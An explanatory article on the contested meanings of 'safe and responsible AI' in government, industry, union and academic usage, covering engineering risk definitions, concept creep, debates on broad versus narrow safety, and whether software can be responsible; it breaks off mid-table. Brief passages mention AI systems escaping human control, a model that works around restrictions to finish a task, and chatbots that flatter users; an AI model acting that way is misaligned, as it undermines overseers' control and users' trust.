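# What "safe and responsible AI" means in policy and industry, and what critics say of it

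## What does "safe and responsible AI" refer to, and where did the phrase come from?

Governments, companies, trade unions and researchers use the phrase "safe and responsible AI" for artificial intelligence whose risks they regard as acceptably managed. The phrase has no agreed definition, and people who agree that AI should be safe and responsible can still want quite different things done. It combines two labels with separate histories. "AI safety" comes from engineering and from research on very advanced AI. Technology companies and consultancies took up "responsible AI" around 2017.

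Google, a British regulator and an American union federation illustrate the phrase's range of uses. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a post on Google's blog, presented the company's approach to safety and security for one of its newest models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has chapters on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, on cyberattacks, on harmful manipulation, and on loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop a system.

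The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms in Britain, wants to support the "safe and responsible adoption" of AI in its markets. It plans no extra rules for AI. Firms are to experiment while meeting their existing duties, such as offering customers fair value, and the FCA expects this approach to help growth and competitiveness.

The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of unions in the United States, has adopted principles for "fair, safe, responsible and worker-centered AI". The principles, set out in its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), include bargaining over new technology, advance notice of job losses, retraining, human review of automated decisions, and legal liability when a system hurts workers. They do not cover biological weapons or loss of control. A scheduling program that cuts a warehouse worker's hours with no right of appeal could pass all of Google's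 weapons tests, and the AFL-CIO would still consider it neither safe nor responsible.

The same disagreement exists within Australia. The Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers* includes evidence from Steven Worrall of Microsoft, who spoke of large gains in productivity and employment from "responsible development and adoption" of AI and cited a forecast of 200,000 new jobs. For the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), responsible uptake means an enforceable agreement with workers. Its *Unions seek enforceable agreements on the use of AI* proposes that employers without one lose access to government contracts and research incentives. The unions also use "safe" in more than one sense. In *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control*, the ACTU's secretary, Melissa Donnelly (2026), writes about cyberattacks and systems that escape human control,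 and calls for licences, audits, compulsory incident reports and a power to ban models. Two months later, the ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation* discussed the government's plan for a regulator alongside 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas.

### The basic vocabulary

Some of the confusion comes from individual words, and one example is enough to clarify what they mean. Suppose a bank uses an AI model to decide who gets a loan.

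In engineering, safety means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, traditionally harm to health, property or the environment. A wrongly refused loan fits that definition badly, so some people widen the word to include it. Others object to this widening, which psychologists call concept creep. Security is protection against people who mean harm, such as a thief who tricks a model into revealing customers' records. Responsibility can mean the duty to take care beforehand or the blame afterwards. Accountability is narrower and means that a named party has to explain a harm and bear the consequences. The FCA's existing rules make senior managers accountable in this sense.

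Ethics is the study of what people ought to do, and one possible answer is that the bank should not automate the decision at all. A system is trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on. Trust is an attitude in the person who relies on it, so customers may well trust a loan model that does not deserve it. Coleman, Baldridge and Demanuele stress in *The terminology of AI regulation* that trust varies with the relationship and the stakes.

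The remaining terms describe different degrees of obligation. A principle is a general aim, such as treating applicants fairly. A standard turns an aim into agreed requirements or measurements, usually through a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A voluntary commitment is a public promise that the bank can drop without legal penalty. A binding rule is one that a court or regulator can enforce. A standard becomes binding only when a law or contract requires it.

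### How "responsible AI" became a label

Concern about the duties of people who build computers is much older than the phrase "safe and responsible AI". In *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*, a history written for the British research programme BRAID, Tollon and Vallor (2025) trace it back to the 1950s. Their history includes the first professional guidelines for computing, in 1966, and the arrival of the term "computer ethics" in 1978. In the early 2010s, a European movement for "responsible research and innovation" gave the word "responsible" a particular meaning. René von Schomberg, one of its main thinkers, held that responsibility for modern innovations attaches mainly to the properties of the product and less to its owners and creators. This left a tension within the movement over whether the product itself has to be responsible or how people use it.

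The label "responsible AI" dates from 2017. Tollon and Vallor call it a "reassuring-sounding banner" under which AI companies and large consulting firms placed research meant to align their products with public expectations of fairness, transparency, accountability, safety and privacy. Meta, Google, Microsoft, IBM, PwC and Accenture have since produced internal documents on it. Microsoft's version already includes safety in its six principles, which are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability.

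A large academic literature on AI ethics existed by then, so the companies could have used the word "ethics". Tollon and Vallor suggest why they preferred "responsible". Ethics invites open questions about right and wrong or the demands of justice, which a company may not want to ask. "Responsible" already sounds like praise, and it suggests the manageable task of following the right process, with checklists, impact assessments and fairness benchmarks that technical staff can run. Tollon and Vallor offer this only as a possible reason, but it fits what the companies went on to build.

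The two vocabularies soon merged. Tollon and Vallor cite a count in which the number of articles with both "AI" and "ethics" in the title rose from 10 in 2015 to 342 in 2020. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI", and policymakers and academics adopted that label too. Alayande and Hampton (2023), in *What will it take for AI to be used responsibly?*, treat "ethical AI" and "trustworthy AI" as variants of "responsible AI" and call the definition contested. According to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), most earlier literature reviews similarly group topics such as fairness and explainability under any one of the three names.

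### How "AI safety" reached governments

AI safety has different origins, partly in engineering, where safety is the work of testers, technical committees and inspectors. Coleman and colleagues give the example of aviation, which sets requirements for the design and maintenance of aircraft, the competence of crews and how flights are conducted.

The other part lies in research on AI far more capable than any that existed at the time. Tollon and Vallor point to a 2012 conference on the impacts and risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Participants asked whether such systems would remain predictable. Tollon and Vallor count this as the first conference on the ethics of AI, but criticise it for dwelling on a speculative future and neglecting bias and discrimination against living people. They see the same split in later debates, between those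 who stress threats to human existence and those who stress labour disruption, energy use or the concentration of power. That future soon came to seem less speculative. By September 2026, as Donnelly recounts, the people building the most advanced systems were openly warning that AI beyond human control was possible in the near future.

Governments began using the term "AI safety" in 2023. That October, President Biden issued an executive order that used it for harms ranging from intellectual property violations to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In November, the British government held its AI Safety Summit, which produced the Bletchley Declaration, and Canada later announced a safety institute. Coleman and colleagues call "AI safety" an umbrella term and find no consistent definition of it across research and regulation.

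By the end of 2023, the meanings of "safe AI" and "responsible AI" overlapped so much that combining the terms did little to narrow either. Companies listed safety as a part of responsible AI, and the US executive order put intellectual property under the heading of safety.

### What the early reviews found

Researchers began checking early on whether documents that used the same words also set the same requirements. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 sets of guidelines in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019) and found that they converged on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, the avoidance of harm, responsibility, and privacy. The guidelines differed widely on what those principles meant, whom they concerned and how to carry them out.

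Nabavi and Browne (2022), in *Five Ps*, found no consensus on what responsibility means for an AI system, and repeated an earlier verdict that industry partnerships had produced "few specific recommendations". In their example, a social media company that finds its platform spreads misinformation can adjust its moderation software, set up an ethics board, or stop designing the platform to maximise engagement. All three can pass as responsible AI, but Nabavi and Browne think the first would leave the cause of the problem untouched. In a 2021 count, the philosopher Paul de Laat found that only half of 24 large technology firms with guidelines had taken any concrete step to apply them. Tollon and Vallor cite this count as grounds for worry about ethics washing, the use of ethical language as a substitute for change.

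Definitions were scarce in academic work as well. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen (2024) examined 254 papers from 2020 and 2021 and found only five that set out what makes AI "responsible". Their search was for papers on privacy combined with ethics, explanation or trust, so many of the 254 may not have needed to define the term. All five definitions include fairness, accountability and transparency, but only two include safety.

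Göllner and colleagues had a similar complaint about the European Commission's policy papers, which kept changing the terms for the goal and never defined "trustworthy AI" concretely. The Commission's expert group did define a trustworthy system as one that is lawful, ethical and robust, as quoted in *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (2025), but "ethical" needs defining as much as "trustworthy" does. Scholars also disagree about which term includes the other. Göllner and colleagues make trustworthiness one part of responsible AI, whereas *Towards a Framework* treats responsible AI as one of the things that help make a system trustworthy.

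The nearest thing to an update, *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers only trustworthiness. Mehrotra and colleagues screened 235 articles from two leading AI ethics conferences and kept 43, excluding other reviews and articles that called for trustworthy AI without defining, measuring or modelling it. Even in this select group, 34 of the 43 papers gave no explicit method for verifying or validating their claims about trustworthiness. Transparency came up in 21 of them and safety in three. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that trustworthiness is a contested idea whose content depends on who has the power to define it.

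Two conferences are a small sample, and the people who attend them may care less about safety than engineers do. But *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives much the same diagnosis from the engineering side. It argues that the field now has enough principles but lacks operational definitions precise enough to check a system against, and standards to match.

### Three uses of the phrase

Some of the vagueness has a simpler source, which is that people apply the phrase to different kinds of thing. It can describe a system, express a promise by an organisation, or name a policy programme. (Tollon and Vallor, who sort the meanings of "responsible AI" slightly differently, also count a field of research and the community around it.)

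In one use, the phrase describes a product. Credit Connect's *FCA launches new AI testing initiative* (2025) reports that an FCA testing scheme helps NatWest, Monzo, Santander and other firms to "develop, assess and deploy safe and responsible AI". If "safe" and "responsible" were defined, someone could examine a particular bank's loan model and find that it does not meet the definitions.

Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026) bases innovation on systems "developed and deployed responsibly from the start". This is a promise about conduct, so the evidence for or against it is what Google's staff do, including which tests they run, what they hold back, and whom they tell when something goes wrong. A company can keep such a promise and still release a system that does harm, while a careless company can avoid harm by luck.

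The Australian government used the phrase to name a 2023 consultation on AI policy, "Safe and responsible AI in Australia". Consumer groups and others wrote in to say what the programme should contain. In its *Submission to the DISR*, the industry department, the consumer group CHOICE asked for an AI commissioner with civil and criminal penalty powers and an ombudsman to settle complaints. The programme would have had the same name whether the government granted all of these requests or none. A bank that takes part in such a programme may be tempted to advertise its chatbot as safe and responsible AI, but customers would still have to ask what anyone had tested.

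## When does an AI system count as safe?

*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". This closely follows the definition engineers have long used for aircraft, cars and power stations. The wording goes back to William Lowrance's 1976 work on acceptable risk, and international standards for electronic safety systems and for cars rest on much the same idea. A system that is safe in this sense can still hurt people, as long as the risk stays within limits that someone has judged tolerable.

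### The engineering definition, step by step

An assessor begins with a list of harms. The list has traditionally covered death, injury and damage to property, and more recently has also included psychological injury and damage to the environment. Engineers treat an unintended harm as an accident and a malicious one as a security event, although Habli points out that medicine complicates this distinction because surgeons cut people on purpose and with good reason.

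The next step is to estimate risk, which is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. To estimate the likelihood, engineers identify hazards, which are specific failures that could lead to harm, and trace the consequences of each. Habli's example is a driving system that misreads a "slow down" sign in fog. Some inputs to the calculation are hard to quantify, such as the quality of the training data or how people will actually use the tool, so the result is less objective than it looks.

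The estimate only makes sense for a fixed context of use. A few stickers on a stop sign can fool a vision system. A diagnostic tool may be safe when used by a doctor who has time to question it, but unsafe in a hospital that bought it to make up for a staff shortage. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, are hard to assess this way. According to Habli, their developers often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose, and the firms that build on them often lack the access to the model and its data needed to estimate the likelihood of harm.

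Finally, someone has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Measurement can't settle this, because the answer depends on who bears the risk and what they get in return. It also depends on how the standard defines safety. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) notes that the car industry defines it as the "absence of unreasonable risk", which in practice means that a car is not dangerous enough for a recall. Koopman compares such a car to a substance that is non-toxic but not necessarily edible.

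### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot holds 50 million conversations a day and one in every 10 million leads to a serious harm, such as a death (both numbers are invented). That would be five serious harms a day, or about 1,800 a year.

Whether the chatbot passes depends first on the threshold. If the company tolerates one serious harm per million conversations, the chatbot passes easily. It fails if a regulator tolerates only one a day, and the company then has to reduce the rate to one in 50 million conversations. A limit per conversation also allows the total number of harms to grow with use. At 500 million conversations a day, the same chatbot would still pass the company's test while causing 50 serious harms a day.

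The choice of which harms to count can change the result even more. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 leaves a user with lasting distress or an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. Counting those cases adds 500 harms a day to the original five.

The result also depends on which users are counted. Suppose teenagers hold one million of the daily conversations and suffer four of the five serious harms. Their rate is four per million conversations, 40 times the average and above even the company's generous limit. The rate for everyone else is about one in 49 million, just above the regulator's much stricter limit of one in 50 million.

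Multiplying likelihood by severity can also hide a difference that many people care about. A second chatbot might cause no deaths in ordinary use, but help someone kill 1,000 people once in every 10 billion conversations. At 50 million conversations a day, that would happen about every 200 days. Both chatbots would cause five deaths a day on average, yet few people would regulate them the same way.

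All of this assumes that the rates of harm are known. If harms occur independently and at random, a tester needs about 30 million conversations without a serious harm to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one in 10 million. A test with a few thousand prompts cannot show that. Habli therefore adds that safety claims should state a degree of confidence, and suggests presenting the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that others can examine.

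### Who makes the judgement

Habli wants the people whom a system affects, or representatives they trust, to help decide which risks are acceptable. This is partly for fairness, since the people who benefit may not be the ones who get hurt. Their participation also helps catch mistakes. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger recall that car engineers based seat belts and crash-test dummies on the average male frame, and that women died in crashes at much higher rates as a result. Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, were less accurate on darker skin and routinely missed dangerously low levels during the COVID pandemic. In both cases, the experts knew how to measure safety but measured it for the wrong population.

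In practice, experts still do most of the judging. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a closed-door session at which 76 experts from 16 countries set out to identify unacceptable risks. They came from government, academia, civil society and industry, including the companies that build the most capable models. This group is broader than a company's own safety team, but consulting it is still very different from asking the teenagers in the example or their parents.

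### How the meaning of "safe" has widened

The first step, the list of harms, has changed most since engineers began applying the definition to AI. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) traces this change using the theory of concept creep, which the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016. "Bullying", for instance, once meant intentional, repeated aggression by a more powerful child. The word later expanded to milder cases, such as unintentional or one-off conduct, which Haslam calls vertical creep. It also expanded to new kinds of case, such as bullying among adults at work and online, which he calls horizontal creep.

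Fearnley and Habli take the engineering definition as their baseline because much AI safety research grew out of safety engineering, industrial standards already contain the definition, and engineers broadly agree on what it means. They acknowledge that the field has other definitions, and that earlier engineers considered injustice, but only as a secondary concern.

They find that the concept of safety has been extended horizontally, to two more kinds of harm. The first is systemic injustice, which harms whole communities or institutions, as when AI discriminates in hiring and lending or produces convincing propaganda that erodes democracy. The British government's AI Safety Institute, for example, counted biased outputs and influence on democracy among the properties relevant to safety. The second is existential risk, the possibility that very advanced AI causes human extinction or an irreversible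 collapse of civilisation.

The vertical extension concerns health. Safety engineers already counted severe psychological damage, such as trauma, as harm. Researchers now also propose safety tests for emotional wellbeing, because chatbots can encourage dependence and social media algorithms can feed anxiety and isolation. Fearnley and Habli link this change to particular concern for vulnerable users. They add that current law does not define psychological harm, so regulators struggle to identify which risks cause it.

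Fearnley and Habli argue that safety now extends to injustice, wellbeing and existential risk mainly because the technology changed. Older systems followed fixed rules in closed settings, whereas an AI system may adapt, converse with millions of people and tailor its output to each of them. This explains the extensions to injustice and wellbeing well. It explains existential risk less well, since human extinction would plainly be harm to human health, which safety engineering has always covered. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create value and meaning. Those losses are a new kind of harm for the field, but extinction itself differs from earlier harms only in its cause and scale.

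Fearnley and Habli name two benefits of a broader meaning of "safe". Risk assessors look at more of what a system does, including how its harms interact and which trade-offs they involve. Developers also have to state which harms they have considered and for whom they have reduced them, because "safe" can mean several things. This should make safety cases clearer.

Widening the meaning of "safety" has caused conflict inside the field. Some researchers think that including injustice overloads the discipline and leaves it ill-defined, while others object to including existential risk and to the philosophical movements associated with it. The wider meaning also blurs the boundaries with AI ethics and AI governance, which makes it harder to say who should prevent a harm and who should answer for it afterwards. Mixing safety with other good qualities makes it harder to design tests and to see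 trade-offs, and at worst lets a company present a general gain in ability as a gain in safety. Fearnley and Habli warn that if everything is a safety issue, the word may become "operationally meaningless". They also warn that a strict return to the old definition would miss real harms. They do not say whether the widening is progress overall, but ask people to state which meaning they are using.

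### The case for a broad meaning

The best-known argument for a broad definition of safety is *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023), published in *Science* as governments were setting up their first AI safety programmes. Lazar, a philosopher, and Nelson, a former White House official, argued that unchecked digital technology has served power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy, so making AI safe has to include protecting those values. They noted that large companies were reportedly investing in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They proposed a sociotechnical approach, which treats an AI system together with the people, organisations and institutions around it.

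The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) also asked for an "expansive" definition, and gave it some structure by sorting harms into four types:

- accidental harms, such as a self-driving car crash or a hiring algorithm that discriminates
- misuse, such as spreading misinformation with generative AI
- structural harms, such as the erosion of democratic institutions
- upstream harms, such as poor working conditions in the supply chain

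The list shows that a broad definition can still be specific. The second step of the engineering method is harder, because engineers can count crashes per million miles but have no similar measure for damage that conversations with an AI system might do to a parliament. Habli and McDermid (2024) ask in *AI Safety* whether safety engineers can realistically address such intangible harms at all. Habli answers that discrimination and threats to democracy deserve systematic attention whether they are classed as safety or ethics, and that engineers should work on them with specialists from other fields. By 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute was also raising the more basic question of who decides what "safe AI" means, which was among its tests for a planned British law, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

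### The case for a narrow meaning

In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, written for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2024) makes a practical case against broadening the term. OSHA, the American agency for workplace safety, protects workers from physical harm, and Albergotti asks readers to imagine it also preventing discrimination, retraining laid-off workers and cutting carbon emissions. Albergotti argues that no single agency or profession could cover every effect of AI, and that people who work on biological weapons should not also have to decide how diverse an image generator's output should be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on extinction risk, told Albergotti that keeping AI from killing everyone and making bank loans fair are different projects and need different names.

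The comparison with OSHA supports dividing the work among agencies, but it is weaker evidence for what "safety" should mean. The United States has a separate agency for discrimination at work, so nobody loses protection when OSHA deals only with injuries. A narrow AI safety agency would leave a gap unless other bodies covered the remaining harms. Albergotti also worries that disputes over bias will make work on catastrophes a partisan issue. That is a reason to be careful about labels, but it doesn't settle which harms matter.

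Appeals to the original meaning of "AI safety" do not settle the question either. Albergotti writes that for most of the previous decade a small group used the term to refer to catastrophic risks. In the same article, Alondra Nelson replies that academics and companies' trust and safety teams had always used a broad definition, and that the British government narrowed it. Both may be right about the communities they have in mind. Fearnley and Habli start from a third community, engineers.

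Another objection is that a broad definition of safety sets no priorities. After the British summit of 2023, the philosopher John Tasioulas said in a comment published by the University of Oxford (2023) that the summit's declaration stretched "safety" to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli cite this as a complaint, but Tasioulas also hoped that the broad usage was an admission that the focus on existential risk had been too restrictive. The Conversation's *Bletchley declaration* likewise argues, at more length, that "safety" offered a politically neutral banner under which rival groups could meet, and that the major question was how to interpret and rank the values they had listed.

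*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) gives an example of what happens when nobody ranks the harms. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights called for protection from discrimination and for independent audits, while California's bill SB 1047 focused on mass casualties and very large financial losses, so a model could satisfy either document and fail the other.

### How catastrophe came to the centre

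*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, finds that the community of people who call their work AI safety is mainly interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". Wang, drawing on this account, traces the community's outlook to early cybernetics and to transhumanism, a movement that hopes to improve human beings through technology. People in the AI safety community expect advanced AI to bring either enormous benefits or ruin, so they concentrate on the technical problem of aligning AI with human aims.

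In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, which they selected by searching two databases for AI terms combined with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align", and by following citations. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning corrupted or unusual data that causes a model to make errors. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the few papers that discussed existential risk directly. They conclude that equating AI safety with existential risk discourages researchers who come to safety from other directions, misleads the public, and creates resistance to safety measures among people who doubt predictions of existential risk.

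The review shows that a lot of ordinary safety research exists, but it cannot show how much weight the community that Ahmed and colleagues studied gives to it. A search for "robust" was bound to find papers on noisy data, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out the online forums where much of the discussion of catastrophe takes place. Their search also ended in November 2023. The third drawback has probably shrunk since then, because the people who build the most advanced systems now give such warnings themselves.

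Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, make the most developed argument for defining the field broadly. They count research as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. They reject a definition limited to future catastrophes because work on present harms deals with the same causes and uses the same methods. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because of the text it learned from. They also reject a definition limited to engineering methods because it would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power.

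Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that the broad definition would reduce harm most. Funders would rank projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent, and work on catastrophes would get priority whenever it ranked highest, which they suspect it would not. But this ranking needs estimates that nobody can make with much confidence, and they note that work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. If funders favor work they can assess, the field could drift away from rare disasters without anyone choosing to, and overlook systems like the second chatbot in the worked example, which would look harmless for months at a time.

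Their definition partly answers the worry about "all values" because it leaves out questions of legitimate power, justice for people already harmed, and openness valued for its own sake. A bank that refuses to explain an accurate loan decision, for example, may wrong the customer without making its model any less safe. Vallor and Luger ask whether safety should be the highest goal, since people can lose justice or liberty in pursuing it.

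### Is safety a property of the model?

The third step, specifying the context of use, is also disputed. Companies commonly test a model before release and treat the results as evidence about its safety. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that a model's safety can't be judged apart from its context of use. Their example is phishing, in which a fraudulent email lures someone to a harmful web page. The email itself may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The harmful part is the page, which the model has no access to, so a model could refuse all phishing only by refusing to write emails. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for instance in email scanners.

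*The difference between AI safety and responsible AI* makes a similar point about "laptop safety", arguing that a laptop is neither safe nor unsafe until somebody uses it. Habli's definition also refers to the use of AI. By contrast, *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as a property of the AI system, namely that it avoids unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals and deployment. Even here, the system can include filters and monitoring as well as the model.

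Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mostly to misuse, and think it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They allow exceptions for content that is wrong in any context, such as sexual images of children. They first included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that example when a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person consented. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replies that some protections work best in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that a blanket rule for either is unhelpful.

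The model itself matters a great deal when it has dangerous abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that information about pathogens was already on the internet and that the laboratory work was the hard part. They were judging the models of early 2024, and their argument weakens as models become able to guide laboratory work. Whether such help leads to deaths still depends on access to materials and equipment, but the model has the ability wherever it runs. If anyone can download the model, its developer can no longer monitor how people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to give early warning of what attackers can do with new models, which requires testing the models.

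The argument is weaker still for actions that no user asked for. The laptop comparison fails here. A better one, from the same article, is an unsafe aeroplane, which is likely to crash even with a skilled pilot. A model that tends to work around restrictions to finish a task may do so in every product built on it. Permissions, monitoring and a way to stop the model all reduce the danger, so context still matters, but the danger does not come from misuse. Checks before sale may also come too late, because such a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it or using it internally. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, complains that many proposals for regulating advanced AI fail to confront the realities of building it safely.

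Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has chapters on weapons and loss of control, risks that depend partly on the model itself. A bank could not learn from tests for these risks whether its loan officers would overrule a bad score.

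## Can an AI system be responsible, or only people?

Suppose a bank's loan model refuses several hundred people who could easily have repaid, because its developer trained it on faulty records. An engineer might say the model is responsible, a regulator might say the bank is, and a lawyer might say the firm that sold the software is. All three could be right, because "responsible" has several senses and only some of them apply to software.

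### Five senses of "responsible"

Modern lists of the senses of "responsibility" often start from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's classification. *What's my role?* (2024) applies his classification to AI in systems where a failure can injure people. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which distinguishes five senses.

In the weakest sense, being responsible for something means helping to cause it. A loan model that helps cause an applicant to be refused is responsible for the refusal in the way that a flood is responsible for a ruined carpet.

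Another sense of responsibility concerns duties. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) divides what comes with a role into tasks, moral duties and legal duties, and argues that software can have only tasks, since it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. The model has the task of scoring applicants, but somebody at the bank or its supplier has the duty to check the scores. *What's my role?* lists some ways this can go wrong: nobody receives the duty, two parties receive it, or the person who has it is never told.

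Accountability, in the sense already described, means being answerable for an act. Philosophers distinguish it from attributability, which is whether the act was voluntary and so the actor's own. A bank's chatbot can give a fluent explanation to a customer the bank has turned down, but Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's "assertions" justify a belief or an action only where people accept responsibility for them. On that view, the customer isn't justified in relying on the explanation until someone at the bank accepts responsibility for it.

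Legal liability means having to pay compensation, obey a court order or face punishment. A company can be liable because the law treats it as a person, but so far the law does not treat software that way. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* treats causation as necessary for liability, but *What's my role?* notes that people can be responsible vicariously, without having contributed to the harm. The usual example is an employer who pays for an employee's mistake.

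The fifth sense is good character, as in "a responsible lender". Read literally, "responsible AI" uses the word in this sense, because the adjective describes the AI. But this sense fits software badly, since a model can at most be reliable and cannot earn a reputation for admitting its mistakes the way a bank can.

The public does not share the philosophers' view that a program can have a task but cannot deserve blame. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of bail decisions, participants assigned more tasks, authority and obligation to humans than to AI programs, but blamed both and held both liable to a similar degree, which is nearly the reverse of that view.

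### The objection to the label

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) objected to the goal of "trustworthy AI" set by the European Commission's expert group. People already tend to treat AI as if it were human, and Ryan thought this especially harmful when it extends to moral relationships such as trust. On most accounts, someone we trust must have motives or be someone we can hold responsible for letting us down. AI has no motives and cannot be held responsible, so Ryan concluded that people can rely on it but cannot, strictly speaking, trust it.

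In 2024 a more general version of the same objection appeared, against any label that applies a word for an agent's virtue to AI, including "responsible AI", "ethical AI" and "caring AI". On this view, only certain kinds of agents can be responsible or trustworthy, and present AI systems are not among them, although future ones might be. Calling a loan model either responsible or irresponsible is therefore a category mistake.

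A category mistake in a label doesn't necessarily hurt anyone, so the argument against the label "responsible AI" needs further premises. Most people will never read the policy behind the label, and it may encourage them to see the product itself as the responsible party. If a customer refused by a bank blames "the AI" instead of the bank, the bank has less reason to compensate anyone or fix the problem. Companies also gain a reason to make products seem more human, since people tend to trust humanlike machines more. Customers may also feel betrayed by a product, even though it is incapable of betrayal.

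The last premise is that little would be lost by changing the label. The qualities that policies demand of the technology already have plainer names: reliable, safe, explainable or interpretable, and sustainable. Where a policy concerns conduct, it can refer to being responsible *about* AI. The title of President Biden's 2023 executive order made this distinction by referring to the "trustworthy development and use" of AI, but the text reverted to "trustworthy AI". By this standard, "safe and responsible AI" can keep the word "safe", but "responsible" has to describe people.

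The objection's weak point is its claim about how labels affect readers. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, participants gave an AI system more responsibility for a picture when the experimenters described the system as an artist rather than an artist's tool. So wording matters, but a story about an artificial artist is a much stronger cue than the phrase "responsible AI" on the cover of a policy paper. Participants in the bail study blamed programs that had no such label, and nobody has shown that the label makes people more likely to do so. The objection's defenders admit that it is speculative and argue that the remedy is easy.

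Viehoff (2023) argues in *Making Trust Safe for AI?* that if trust applies only to agents, people also lose a way to say that they distrust a machine. Yet a patient who says she distrusts a diagnostic tool seems to make sense. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) defends the narrower usage, arguing that trust works only when the trusted party can respond to it. Institutions can respond but today's narrow AI systems cannot, so people should direct their trust at whoever can be held responsible. The patient could then say that the tool is unreliable, or that the hospital was wrong to buy it, which would also make clear whom to complain to.

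### The reply that it is only shorthand

Defenders of the term "responsible AI" can reply that nobody who writes these policies thinks software has a conscience. The term is short for responsible people and institutions, much as "responsible tourism" refers to the conduct of the people involved in tourism.

The best evidence for this reply comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries. Despite its title, the OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) is entirely about the responsibilities of companies, not of software. Under this voluntary guidance, multinational companies should look for harms that they cause, contribute to or are directly linked to through their business relationships, and should help to remedy those they have caused or contributed to. The guidance covers companies that develop or use AI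 systems, as well as those that label data, rent out computing power or invest.

This answers the charge of confusion for people who read such documents, but it is less help to a customer who sees "responsible AI" in an advertisement. It also leaves open which people the phrase refers to. That problem is harder, because critics also accuse companies of spreading responsibility among so many parties that none has to answer for a harm.

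The computer scientist Andrew Ng, in *The difference between AI safety and responsible AI*, prefers the word "responsible" because it points to people. It reminds developers that it is their job not to build harmful products, and to discourage people from misusing good ones. Ng objects to "AI safety" for the same reason that is behind the laptop comparison, that harm comes from applications, such as fake pornography, misinformation, unsafe medical diagnoses and addictive products. He wrote during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, had said he was not there to talk about AI safety. Ng also hoped the change of wording would speed up AI's benefits, and blamed the 2023 Bletchley summit for slowing European development without making anyone safer.

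Ng wants to keep the word "responsible" in "safe and responsible AI" and the philosophers want to keep "safe", but they largely agree about where responsibility lies. At one point Ng writes "responsible [use of] AI", which is close to the rewording the philosophers ask for.

Ng's version assigns duties to those who build applications and those who use them, but largely leaves out those who train the underlying model. An addictive chatbot's tendency to flatter users may come from that training. A small firm that builds a tutoring service on the model did not choose this tendency and may be unable to remove it.

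### Do official definitions leave people out?

Who built an AI system also matters for how governments define AI. In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for clear accountability so that responsibility is "never outsourced to an algorithm", SpaceDaily reported. He had just proposed the members of a UN scientific panel on AI. Five months later, Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, accused the panel of describing a "system from nowhere".

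Salvaggio, who studies AI and the humanities at Cambridge, compared four official definitions and found that human designers and developers gradually drop out of them. The table also includes the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act (2021), as reproduced in Digital Policy Alert's *TITLE I*.

| Definition | Objectives | Design |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
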